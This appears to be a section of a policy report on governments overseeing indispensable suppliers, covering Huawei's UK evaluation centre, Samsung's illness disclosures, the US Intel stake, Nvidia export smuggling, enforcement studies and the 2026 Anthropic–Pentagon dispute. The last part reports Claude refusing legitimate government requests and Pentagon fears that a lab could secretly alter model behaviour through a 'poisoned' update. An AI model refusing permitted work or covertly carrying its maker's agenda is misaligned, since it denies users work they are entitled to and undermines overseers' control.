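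The centre could not make Huawei write better software, but the Act let the government penalise the operators that used it. Huawei's programmers were in China, where British officials had little power over them, but the operators were in Britain and needed British permission to do business.

### Did the centre lend Huawei credibility?

Supporters of the centre can point out that its engineers, though paid by Huawei, found hundreds of faults a year and withheld the most serious from the company until Britain had time to respond. Huawei's executives on the Oversight Board agreed to publish reports that called the company's engineering seriously defective. If the government had trusted Huawei, or left testing to each operator, it would probably have known much less about the equipment it relied on.

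Critics can argue that the centre made it easier to keep buying from a supplier the government considered high-risk. British operators had chosen Huawei years before the centre opened, so the centre did not create their dependence. But in January 2020 the government made the centre's work a condition of using Huawei in 5G, which gave operators a reason to think the risk was under control.

Huawei also used the inspections to promote itself. After the 2020 report, a spokesperson said that the "rigorous review sets a precedent" for cooperation between governments and companies, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. The board made this easier by writing that Britain's overall strategy ensured that "risks are adequately managed", although it gave only limited assurance about the long term. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no 'significant improvement'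 in Huawei's overall security practices* summarised the same report as finding that all the perceived risks were manageable.

The board repeatedly described the discovery of defects as a sign that the system was working. This was a reasonable comment on the engineers, but it meant that almost any report could count as a success, because few faults would have suggested that Huawei was safe and many suggested that the oversight was good. A better test would have been whether Huawei's new products contained fewer serious faults than its old ones, and by 2020 the engineers saw only limited improvement.

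On balance, the centre provided good information but was a poor source of reassurance. Its most serious failure came before 2018, when the board told ministers that the risks were sufficiently mitigated even though nobody could show that the inspected code was the code in use. A government that copies the model, for AI labs or any other firms, should require that proof before offering any assurance.

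Huawei also called for all suppliers to face the same scrutiny, which was fair, because by mid-2020 it was still the only one with an inspection arrangement of this kind. The board's reports show that Huawei's software fell short of good practice, but they cannot show how much better its competitors' software was.

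## Chipmakers: Samsung, Intel and Nvidia

Britain let security-cleared engineers check Huawei's secret source code. In South Korea, by contrast, when sick workers asked what they had been breathing in Samsung's chip factories, the government decided that some of the safety measurements were technology it had to protect.

Semiconductors made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports in 2018, and Samsung was the country's largest chipmaker. The United States wants Intel to make advanced processors domestically, and it relies on Nvidia to design most of the chips that train AI models. In 2025 the US government became a shareholder in Intel. In November 2026 President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring back its chief executive while prosecutors were investigating two of the company's customers over chips smuggled to China.

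### Leukaemia among Samsung's workers

Hwang Yu-mi, who had worked on a Samsung chip line, died of leukaemia in 2007 at 22. Her father, Hwang Sang-ki, founded SHARPS, a group that campaigns for sick semiconductor workers, according to ISHN, a workplace safety magazine. The state agency that compensates people for industrial illness rejected his claim and those of several other families. In 2011 a Seoul court ruled that the deaths of Hwang Yu-mi and a colleague were work-related, but it turned down three other claims. An appeal court upheld the two successful claims in 2014.

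The best evidence about the industry as a whole is a ten-year study of about 200,000 current and former workers at six chip companies, which the Korea Occupational Safety and Health Agency published in 2019. Women in the industry were 1.55 times as likely as other workers to develop leukaemia and 2.3 times as likely to die of it. For non-Hodgkin lymphoma, another blood cancer, the ratios were 1.92 and 3.68.

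The leukaemia ratios were lower, at 1.19 and 1.71, when the agency compared the women with the general population. People with jobs tend to be healthier than the population as a whole, so other workers are probably the fairer comparison. But leukaemia is rare, which makes the ratios imprecise, and the agency could not identify a chemical that caused the extra cases. It still thought working conditions had probably contributed, because the risk tended to be higher among operators and engineers in the clean rooms where companies make the chips.

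Even a sound study of this kind could not settle an individual claim. If work caused all the excess leukaemia among these women compared with other workers, it would account for about 35% of their cases (0.55 ÷ 1.55), but the statistics could not identify which ones. A family therefore needed records of what its relative had been exposed to.

### The measurement reports

South Korean employers have to measure harmful substances in their workplaces and report the results to the labour ministry. IPEN's *Working to Live, Risking their lives* argues that the country's freedom-of-information law entitled anyone, including workers, to see these reports. Samsung refused to disclose them or disclosed only parts of them.

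The reports were also imperfect evidence. An advisory report on Samsung's chip plants, as summarised by the South Korean civic group PSPD, found that the company left several chemicals out of its exposure controls because the law did not require them to be included. The advisers also found errors in the number, duration and timing of Samsung's samples. Samsung says that it never used benzene, a known cause of leukaemia, in chipmaking, and that researchers in 2009 found an average of 0.33 parts per billion, against an industry limit of 1,000. That finding is reassuring about benzene in 2009, but not about other chemicals or earlier years.

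In August 2017 the Supreme Court made it easier for workers to win cases without data on their exposure. It ruled for a former Samsung display worker with multiple sclerosis, and said that when a company or ministry had withheld such information, judges should take this into account in the worker's favour.

The following February the Daejeon High Court ordered the labour ministry to release the reports on Samsung's Onyang plant to the family of a worker who had died of leukaemia. The ministry accepted the ruling and prepared to release reports on other plants too. Samsung challenged the wider release and asked the industry ministry whether the reports contained "national core technology". South Korean law gives this status to technology whose loss to foreigners could seriously harm national security or the economy.

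On 17 April 2018 the industry ministry's expert committee found that the reports for 2009 to 2017 contained such technology. It reasoned that competitors could work out Samsung's methods from the names and layout of its processes, the brand names of its chemicals and the amounts it used each month. Within two days, an administrative appeals commission and a court in Suwon had suspended the release. In July the commission allowed a partial release that left out core technology and trade secrets, and in August 2019 the Suwon court ruled in Samsung's favour on the disputed parts.

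The committee's job was to protect technology, and it may well have been right that a rival could learn something from the reports. It did not have to consider what a sick worker needed to know. Most claimants could have managed without the factory layouts if they could see which substances Samsung had measured and how much of each it had found.

South Korea could have allowed a form of cleared access to the rest. The US nuclear regulator lets opponents of a power plant read protected security information under a court-style order. A claimant's doctor could have read Samsung's full reports on similar terms. This would have helped individual families but would not have let independent scientists publish what they found.

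### A settlement, a stricter law and a pardon

In January 2016 Samsung and the workers' groups agreed to set up an outside committee on factory safety. The committee could examine how Samsung managed chemicals and recommend that the company disclose more, but could not order it to do so. Mediation over compensation began in 2014, broke down, and succeeded only in 2018. That November Samsung apologised for not managing health risks properly and agreed to pay up to 150 million won (about $133,000 at the time) to each person who had fallen ill. Payments are to continue until October 2028. ISHN put the number of deaths at about 70 and noted that Samsung did not accept in its apology that factory conditions had directly caused the illnesses.

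In August 2019, a month after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea, the National Assembly amended the law that protects industrial technology. Public bodies may now disclose information about national core technology only if this would not harm national security or the economy. The older freedom-of-information law let officials release trade secrets when people's lives or health were at stake, but the amendment has no such exception. The amendment also made it an offence to obtain information lawfully and then use it for a different purpose. A worker who requested a report for a compensation claim and then showed it to a journalist might therefore be prosecuted.

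South Korea's reliance on Samsung also helped the company's leader, Lee Jae-yong. In January 2021 a court sentenced him to 30 months in prison for bribing a confidante of President Park Geun-hye. The government released him on parole that August, after he had served about 18 months in all. President Yoon Suk-yeol pardoned him in August 2022. The justice minister said the country needed business leaders to help it overcome an economic crisis by investing and creating jobs.

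Lee's sentence had already ended by then, so the pardon mainly lifted a five-year restriction on his working for Samsung. That restriction was the penalty most likely to affect the company, and the government removed it because the company was important. Earlier presidents had pardoned Lee's father, Lee Kun-hee, in 1997 and 2009. A Samsung leader considering paying a bribe could reasonably have expected to escape part of the punishment.

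### The US stake in Intel

Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, the government offered Intel grants to build factories in the United States and paid them as the company met agreed milestones. On 7 August 2025, President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan kept his job, and on 22 August Intel agreed to give the government shares in return for grants it had been awarded but not yet paid.

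According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, the US government would pay $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million shares, an average of $20.47 each. That was about 17% below Intel's closing price of $24.80 that day. The stake came to 9.9% of the company, counting all the shares that Intel might have to issue, according to Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025). About a third of the money is for Secure Enclave, a programme for making chips for the military, and the government receives the corresponding shares only as it pays that money.

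Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists the conditions that the government dropped in exchange.

| | Original grant agreement | Share deal |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | In stages, as projects met milestones | $5.7 billion at once, $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave |
| Return to the state | A share of each project's cash flow above a threshold | Shares that rise and fall with Intel's value |
| Workforce | Specific policies required | Only what the law requires |
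| Conditions that remain | | Limits on using the money for dividends or share buybacks, expanding in certain countries, and research or licensing with certain foreign entities |

If Intel breaks the remaining conditions, the Commerce Department may be able to reclaim some or all of the money.

The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, as Intel said when it announced the deal. The government must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, except where a vote would breach the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. This protects Intel's managers from other shareholders, because a tenth of the shares now count against anyone who tries to replace the directors. Intel warned investors that the arrangement would reduce their influence.

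The state does have one strong means of control. Until August 2030, it can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its foundry business, the factories that make chips for itself and other companies, falls below 51%. At Intel's share price of about $55 in early November 2026, that right would have been worth roughly $8.5 billion, mostly at other shareholders' expense. Intel would therefore need a strong reason to sell the factories.

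Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, valued the government's stake in Intel at $61 billion when the share price peaked in June 2026 and $24 billion on 6 November. The November value was still almost three times what the government had paid.

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the company's board and the Commerce Department over the deal, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). Documents from the case suggest that officials did not let Intel negotiate the size of the stake. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* that a judge would hear the case on 10 December.

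### Does a shareholder state see more?

As a shareholder, the government probably learns less about Intel than it did under the funding milestones. Those milestones gave officials a reason to ask how each factory was progressing and a way to withhold money if progress was poor. The government gave them up in exchange for ordinary shares, which provide neither. It can still question Intel as a customer, through Secure Enclave, and as a regulator, but it could do both before it took the shares.

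Whether the stake makes the government more lenient depends on the penalty. Suppose an agency fined Intel $1 billion. The government's shares would lose about $100 million in value, but the Treasury would collect the full fine, leaving the government about $900 million better off. If the agency instead refused an export licence and Intel's value fell by $10 billion, the government would lose about $1 billion and collect nothing. Owning shares therefore gives a government little reason to avoid fines but some reason to avoid bans, which are often more useful when something is dangerous.

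A billion dollars is a small sum for the US government, and officials who want advanced chips made in America would have hesitated to harm Intel anyway. The government's stake may influence them more because a rising share price looks like a political success than because of the money. So far there is no clear case of an agency treating Intel leniently because of the shares. The government's financial interest in Westinghouse creates the same temptation to be lenient in an industry where the regulator's decisions can prevent a nuclear accident.

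### Nvidia and the export rules

Oversight of Nvidia has been about security rather than product safety. The dispute is over whether its chips reached China in breach of US export controls and whether Nvidia did enough to prevent it. Nobody in the dispute has alleged that the chips injure people who make or use them.

The Commerce Department has restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, in return for export licences. That December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share of the revenue. Under these terms, an official who refuses a licence on security grounds also gives up government revenue.

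Prosecutors have concentrated on companies and people further down the supply chain. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving seemingly legitimate companies, relabelled goods and transit points in South-East Asia. In October 2026 Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers with*, 2026). Federal authorities also arrested the owner of a California technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*).

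Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that smugglers were getting the company's best chips into China. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips." He said the problem lay with buyers further down the supply chain.

Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that the Justice Department is investigating. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into the company, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia later learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

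At least five months therefore passed between when Huang learned of the investigation and when sales ended. This matters legally because US export rules forbid a company to sell goods that it knows the buyer will divert, and "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the buyer will do so. An investigation is a reason to check a customer, though it does not prove guilt. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so.

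### Huang's return

In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted.

On 17 November Nvidia's chairman told investors that the company did not intend to bring Huang back. Trump then campaigned publicly for Huang's return and, according to Semafor, telephoned a board meeting to argue for it. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, saying that "senior levels of the United States government" had given it confidence that he posed no security risk. "We have to protect our geniuses," a White House spokesman told Mollman (*Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, 2026).

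Trump said the Justice Department had done "a pretty good investigation" and felt that Huang was "exonerated", according to ABC News' *Blanche* (2026). But the department had not formally investigated him, according to Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche relied on the department's investigations of Super Micro and Megaspeed, which had found no evidence that Huang knowingly sent sensitive technology to China. Nvidia was not a target of either investigation and had supplied documents and interviews that contributed to that finding.

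Nvidia's directors thus relied on the government's assurance, which rested partly on evidence from Nvidia. The Pentagon's 1981 study of AT&T had a similar weakness. In Nvidia's case, the investigators also had evidence from elsewhere, and officials told Reuters that they knew of nothing about Huang that would justify a counterintelligence investigation. Prosecutors need some grounds before they investigate a person. But finding nothing against Huang in inquiries into two customers is far from exonerating him.

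On 6 December, Blanche was more careful than Trump. He called Nvidia a "good corporate citizen" that complied with the law and helped investigators, and said the Justice Department had no evidence of a crime by the company or Huang. But he added that anyone at Nvidia who turned out to have committed a crime would be charged, "whether it's their CEO or someone lower" (Ma, 2026, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated' but AG Blanche leaves open*). Nvidia had delayed filing its quarterly results because of its own unfinished inquiry into whether Huang's relationship led to any violation of US law.

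### Congress and the limits of Nvidia's knowledge

Lawmakers from both parties were much less satisfied. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, accused the Justice Department of failing to investigate the security risks (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Raskin’s Statement on DOJ’s Failure to Investigate National Security Risks*, 2026). The Republican chair of the House China committee called Huang's testimony "not credible" (Stanciuc, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*, 2026).

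Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that he did not care "how indispensable you or others think you are" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott asked whether the country could trust such companies with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of security. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he refused to appear on 17 December.

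The main evidence that dependence protected Nvidia is the White House's behaviour. The president lobbied for an executive's return before the company had finished investigating him, and the president's spokesman justified this by citing the executive's value to the country. The decision to prosecute brokers instead of Nvidia is weaker evidence. Blanche says brokers lied and falsified records to get servers into China, and if they also deceived Nvidia, prosecutors are charging the right people.

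Nvidia may also not know where many of its chips are. It sells to computer manufacturers, whose machines go to data centres, which may rent them to someone else. Huang told senators that these final users were "not my customers". Nvidia has developed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help identify and locate its chips, but he said that not every customer or country would accept it. The company has created a board committee on export controls and the post of chief compliance officer. Both report within the company, so the government would still need its own way to check their findings.

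## What studies of many firms show about lenient enforcement

The cases of Boeing, BAE and Nvidia suggest that governments go easy on firms they need. But these cases are well known because they were scandals, and a firm that was easy to replace might have got the same treatment without anyone noticing. Researchers who compare hundreds or thousands of firms can find out how much leniency is normal. Dependence is hard to measure, so they use something easier to observe, such as an executive's earlier career, who owns a plant, or how much a company sells to the government.

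### Worker deaths at politically connected Chinese firms

Fisman and Wang (2015) found in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* that Chinese companies run by former officials had far more fatal accidents than other companies. They studied 276 listed companies in mining, oil, metals, chemicals and construction, which had 1,332 deaths in all from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as run by former officials if its chairman, chief executive or one of their deputies had been mayor or vice-mayor of the company's home city, or had held a post of at least that rank in provincial or central government.

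Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at other companies. In a company with 10,000 workers, those rates would mean one death about every 14 months instead of one about every four years. Connected companies were also larger, and the state owned more of their shares. But most of the gap remained after Fisman and Wang allowed for size, state ownership, industry, province and year.

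The study also examined companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the period. Their death rate averaged 0.039 per 1,000 workers when they were not connected. It was about 0.05 higher when they were, which is more than double.

Companies sometimes hide deaths, so Fisman and Wang separately counted accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to conceal. Connected companies had more than three times the usual rate of these too. In the 30 trading days after an accident, connected companies' shares fell about 8% further than other companies' shares. This suggests that companies didn't hire former officials simply because they already expected accidents and wanted help with the consequences, since investors should then have stayed fairly calm.

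The evidence about inspections is thinner. Companies did not have to disclose safety violations, so Fisman and Wang searched newspapers for reports of major ones. In years without deaths, companies whose connections changed had a reported violation rate of 4.6% while unconnected and zero while connected. The numbers are so small that chance could fairly easily explain this gap (p = 0.11). In years with deaths, the rate was about 16% whether or not the company was connected. This fits the idea that inspectors left connected companies alone until someone died, but the deaths themselves are much stronger evidence that something was wrong.

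Some provinces introduced "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made officials' promotion depend on meeting a safety target. In provinces that adopted the rules during the study, death rates fell by 86% at connected companies and 30% at the others. The rules may not explain the whole difference, because deaths were falling across the country anyway and the rules gave officials a new reason to help hide them. Connected companies also seemed to escape more pollution fines once the rules were in force. Fisman and Wang suggest that these companies began using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead of safety rules.

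Executives' connections to local officials and a government's dependence on their company don't always occur together. A chemical plant that employs a former mayor, for example, may have many competitors. Local officials still had some reason to protect both well-connected companies and irreplaceable ones, because the state judged officials on economic growth.

### Public and private plants in the United States

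State ownership is another kind of closeness to government. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities that do the same job under the same rules. They used records of about 4,100 power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and of 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for differences between states and years, and for local conditions such as poverty and unemployment.

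| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant or hospital breaks clean air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Power plant or hospital is a high-priority violator | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water utility's health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utility's testing and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for a violating power plant or hospital | About 1% less likely | No |
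| Fine for a violating power plant or hospital | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a violating water utility | About 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The evidence that public facilities broke the rules more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that regulators treated them leniently, where only the difference in fines is clear. However, when Konisky and Teodoro added other industries to the clean air comparison, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the facilities were then too varied to compare.

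Konisky and Teodoro give several reasons why ownership might matter. A public hospital needs political approval to raise money for new equipment, and fining it takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect. Regulators also cannot realistically close an agency that is the only provider of an essential service. For example, they could hardly shut down the US Navy for polluting.

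The last reason is dependence, but the study is a poor test of it. A town usually cannot do without its water company, whether the city or private investors own it. Dependence is therefore roughly the same for public and private utilities, and any difference between them probably comes from ownership. A test of dependence would have to compare utilities that a rival could replace and utilities that no rival could.

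### Contractors accused of fraud

American agencies do not seem to punish contractors for an accusation alone. *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) studied companies that whistleblowers had accused of defrauding the government. Agencies kept buying as much from these companies as before, but replaced about 14% of their cost-plus contracts, which reimburse costs and add a fee, with fixed-price contracts. A contractor on a fixed price cannot raise its bill by inflating its costs. After a settlement, agencies cut their purchases from the company by about 15%.

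Buying from a company while investigators examine an unproven claim is hardly lenient. The later cut is a penalty, though a much milder one than debarment.

The change of contract may affect safety inspections as well. In *Unraveling the Impact of Distributed Government Authority*, Abdurakhmonov, Yu and Shi (2026) link fixed-price contracts to less frequent checks on defence contractors by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, and cost-plus contracts to more frequent ones. Their explanation is that the Pentagon vets fixed-price contractors thoroughly before the award, which reassures other agencies.

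If both studies are right, moving an accused contractor to fixed prices could protect the government's money but also lead to fewer safety inspections. That would be unfortunate, because a contractor on a fixed price keeps whatever it saves by skimping on safety. However, Abdurakhmonov and colleagues measured how the Pentagon buys, and either type of contract can go to a company that is hard to replace.

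Doing business with the government can also attract more scrutiny. In *Targets of Convenience?*, Gillette, Polk and Stinson found that among listed American contractors, those with above-median government sales wrote roughly a fifth more in their annual reports about scrutiny by the tax authorities. So did those that got an above-median share of their revenue from the government. The researchers suspect that tax inspectors choose these companies because they are easy to find and unlikely to resist. But companies that were both large contractors and heavily reliant on the government wrote less about the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the financial markets regulator.

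The pattern outside taxation could mean leniency, or that companies with so much to lose behave better. Annual reports are also only indirect evidence of what agencies do. Gillette and colleagues measured how much a company needs the government, whereas with a strategic champion the government needs the company. A maker of army uniforms might get all its revenue from government orders and still be easy to replace.

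### Ordinary contractors rarely face debarment either

Under the Service Contract Act, which sets minimum pay on federal service contracts, a contractor that breaks the rules is supposed to be barred from federal contracts for three years, except in "unusual circumstances". According to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Congressionally Mandated Study on Contractor Debarments for Violations of U.S. Labor Laws* (2022), the Labor Department found violations in 3,562 investigations between fiscal years 2014 and 2019, but only 60 debarments (1.7%) followed.

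The department recovered $224 million in back pay. It had limited staff, and it cared more about recovering workers' pay and keeping them in their jobs than about excluding their employers. These reasons apply to contractors of every kind, including ones the government could replace easily.

If agencies seldom debar anyone, the fact that Boeing and BAE escaped debarment is weak evidence that some contractors are "too big to debar". The rates are not directly comparable, though, because underpaying cleaners or guards is a different offence from deceiving a safety regulator.

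The Acquisition Innovation Research Center worried about the supply of defence equipment when it considered making debarment automatic for more violations. Between 2015 and 2019, the Labor Department cited at least 727 of the Pentagon's 114,000 contractors for wilful or repeated breaches of safety or pay law. These companies made up 0.6% of contractors but held 12% of the contract money. About 32% of the money paid to the 100 largest defence contractors in 2021 went to apparent affiliates of companies that had repeatedly or wilfully broken the general wage law.

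Large companies have more employees and subsidiaries, so they are more likely to have at least one violation somewhere. These figures therefore do not show that large contractors behave worse, but they do show how misleading a count of companies can be. Members of Congress had noted that companies cited for wilful or repeated pay violations made up less than half a percent of the Pentagon's contractors, and suggested that more responsible companies could perhaps replace them. Replacing that many small firms would be much easier than replacing a few of the largest.

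### Violations that nobody records

Most of these researchers had to rely on official records, and leniency can affect what those records contain. Suppose ordinary firms and favoured firms each commit 100 serious violations. Inspectors record 80 of those at ordinary firms and impose fines for 40. At favoured firms they record only the 20 most blatant and impose fines for 15.

Regulators fined ordinary firms for 40% of their violations and favoured firms for 15%, because they left most of the favoured firms' violations unrecorded. A researcher who saw only the records would conclude that favoured firms broke the rules a quarter as often as ordinary firms, and that regulators fined them for 75% of their violations, compared with 50% for ordinary firms.

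Records of American defence contractors have large gaps of this kind. Congress's auditor, GAO, selected 192 companies with Pentagon manufacturing or construction contracts. Over five years, federal or state safety agencies had inspected 106 of them and cited 83. They had not inspected the other 86, so those companies had no citations from that period. Recorded violations can also be hard to link to a contractor. In about 40% of cases, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, the safety data lacked the company number needed to match them with contracts.

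*Predicting Federal Contractor Misconduct*, a preliminary paper by Alford, Hansen and Hermis (2021), followed 40 listed contractors from 2008 to 2016 using a misconduct database compiled by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Larger companies, and those that sold more to the government, were more likely to have misconduct on record. But every company was in the sample because the database had recorded misconduct by it at some point, so there were no contractors with clean records for comparison. The pattern may also arise partly because companies with more contracts have more chances to break a rule.

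Alford and colleagues also found less recorded misconduct at companies whose largest contract came from the Pentagon. They suggest that strong oversight explains this, but the records would look the same if an agency overlooked offences by suppliers it needed.

The Chinese study is the least vulnerable to underreporting, because a death is harder to hide than a faulty guard rail. The American environmental study is more vulnerable, since states underreport drinking water violations to the federal government. Konisky and Teodoro argue that officials are more likely to overlook violations by public agencies than by private firms. If so, the true difference in compliance is larger than the one they found.

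### How far this reaches firms with no substitute

The studies make it quite likely that officials treat some firms leniently for political reasons, and the deaths in China suggest that this harms workers. They provide much less evidence about dependence, because none of the researchers, including those who did the newer work on safety inspections and tax scrutiny, measured how long the government would take to replace a firm.

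Larger samples alone would not fix the problem, because very few firms are irreplaceable. Suppose 300 contractors settled fraud cases, and agencies cut their purchases from 295 of them by 15% but spared the other five, which were sole suppliers. The average cut would be 14.75%, too close to 15% to reveal the five exceptions.

Researchers could run a better test by starting with the sole-source and fragile suppliers that the Pentagon already identifies as risks in its own assessment. They could match these suppliers with inspection and penalty records, then check whether agencies became more lenient when a rival closed or stricter when a new one appeared. The 2006 merger of Boeing's and Lockheed's launch businesses was one such change, but a convincing study would need many more cases.

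Until someone does this, individual cases remain the best evidence about firms with no substitute, especially where documents show why officials held back. The Chinese promotion rules may be useful to governments that depend on such firms, because they appear to have reduced deaths by changing what officials stood to lose, without giving the state any new suppliers. But provincial governments introduced those rules under pressure from Beijing to reduce deaths, while an inspector at a sole supplier may have superiors who mainly want the next delivery.

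## Anthropic and the Pentagon: contract terms as a means of control

In 2026 the US government took severe action against a supplier it relied on. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, the AI lab Anthropic's model, which was running on classified military networks. His Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. They were reacting to a failed contract negotiation in which Anthropic wanted to limit what the military could do with Claude, and the Pentagon would accept only the limits set by law.

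### How Claude reached classified networks

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Toh and Mullins note that Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on the military's classified networks.

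In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The companies were to develop AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for national security work.

Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave its commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. But Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it had to trust the Pentagon to follow these contract terms.

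### From the February deadline to the removal order

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for millions of service members, civilian staff and contractors. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, in a memo with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into every AI contract.

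Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two main ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

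Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, banning Claude as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide it without the restrictions.

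Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those already using it, like the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within days, several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, began to end their use of Claude.

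The formal findings came afterwards. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memo on the risk Anthropic posed. On 3 March Hegseth signed a *supply-chain-risk designation*, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, which lets agencies exclude it. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The San Francisco court dates the order to 5 March and the appeals court to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

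### The Pentagon's argument

Commanders need to know before an operation begins that their equipment will work as directed. AI labs train some of their restrictions into the model itself, so a model might refuse an order at a critical moment. Refusals had already happened in less critical settings. The appeals court noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

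Contractual limits can also interfere with operations, because someone has to decide what they mean. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered to make exceptions to one of their limits, but only if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. He also said that an Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but a general could reasonably object to having to find out whether a supplier approves of an operation.

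The Pentagon also feared sabotage. Nobody can fully inspect how a large AI model reaches its answers, and Michael argued that a company with strong views on how the military should behave might secretly build those views into a later version of its model.

Another argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI lab. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the only group to file a brief for the government in the appeals court, said that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). This argument would apply equally to a supplier with much less popular restrictions than Anthropic's.

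### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic did not dispute that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, but argued that the government had punished the company for taking a lawful position in a negotiation and defending it in public.

Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not carry out most of the sabotage Michael described. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or switch it off remotely. To update Claude, Anthropic has to supply a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government did not rebut this evidence. It instead cited the danger of a "poisoned" update, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

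The timing also helped Anthropic. The Pentagon had no record of any concern about it as a supply chain risk before 2 March. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

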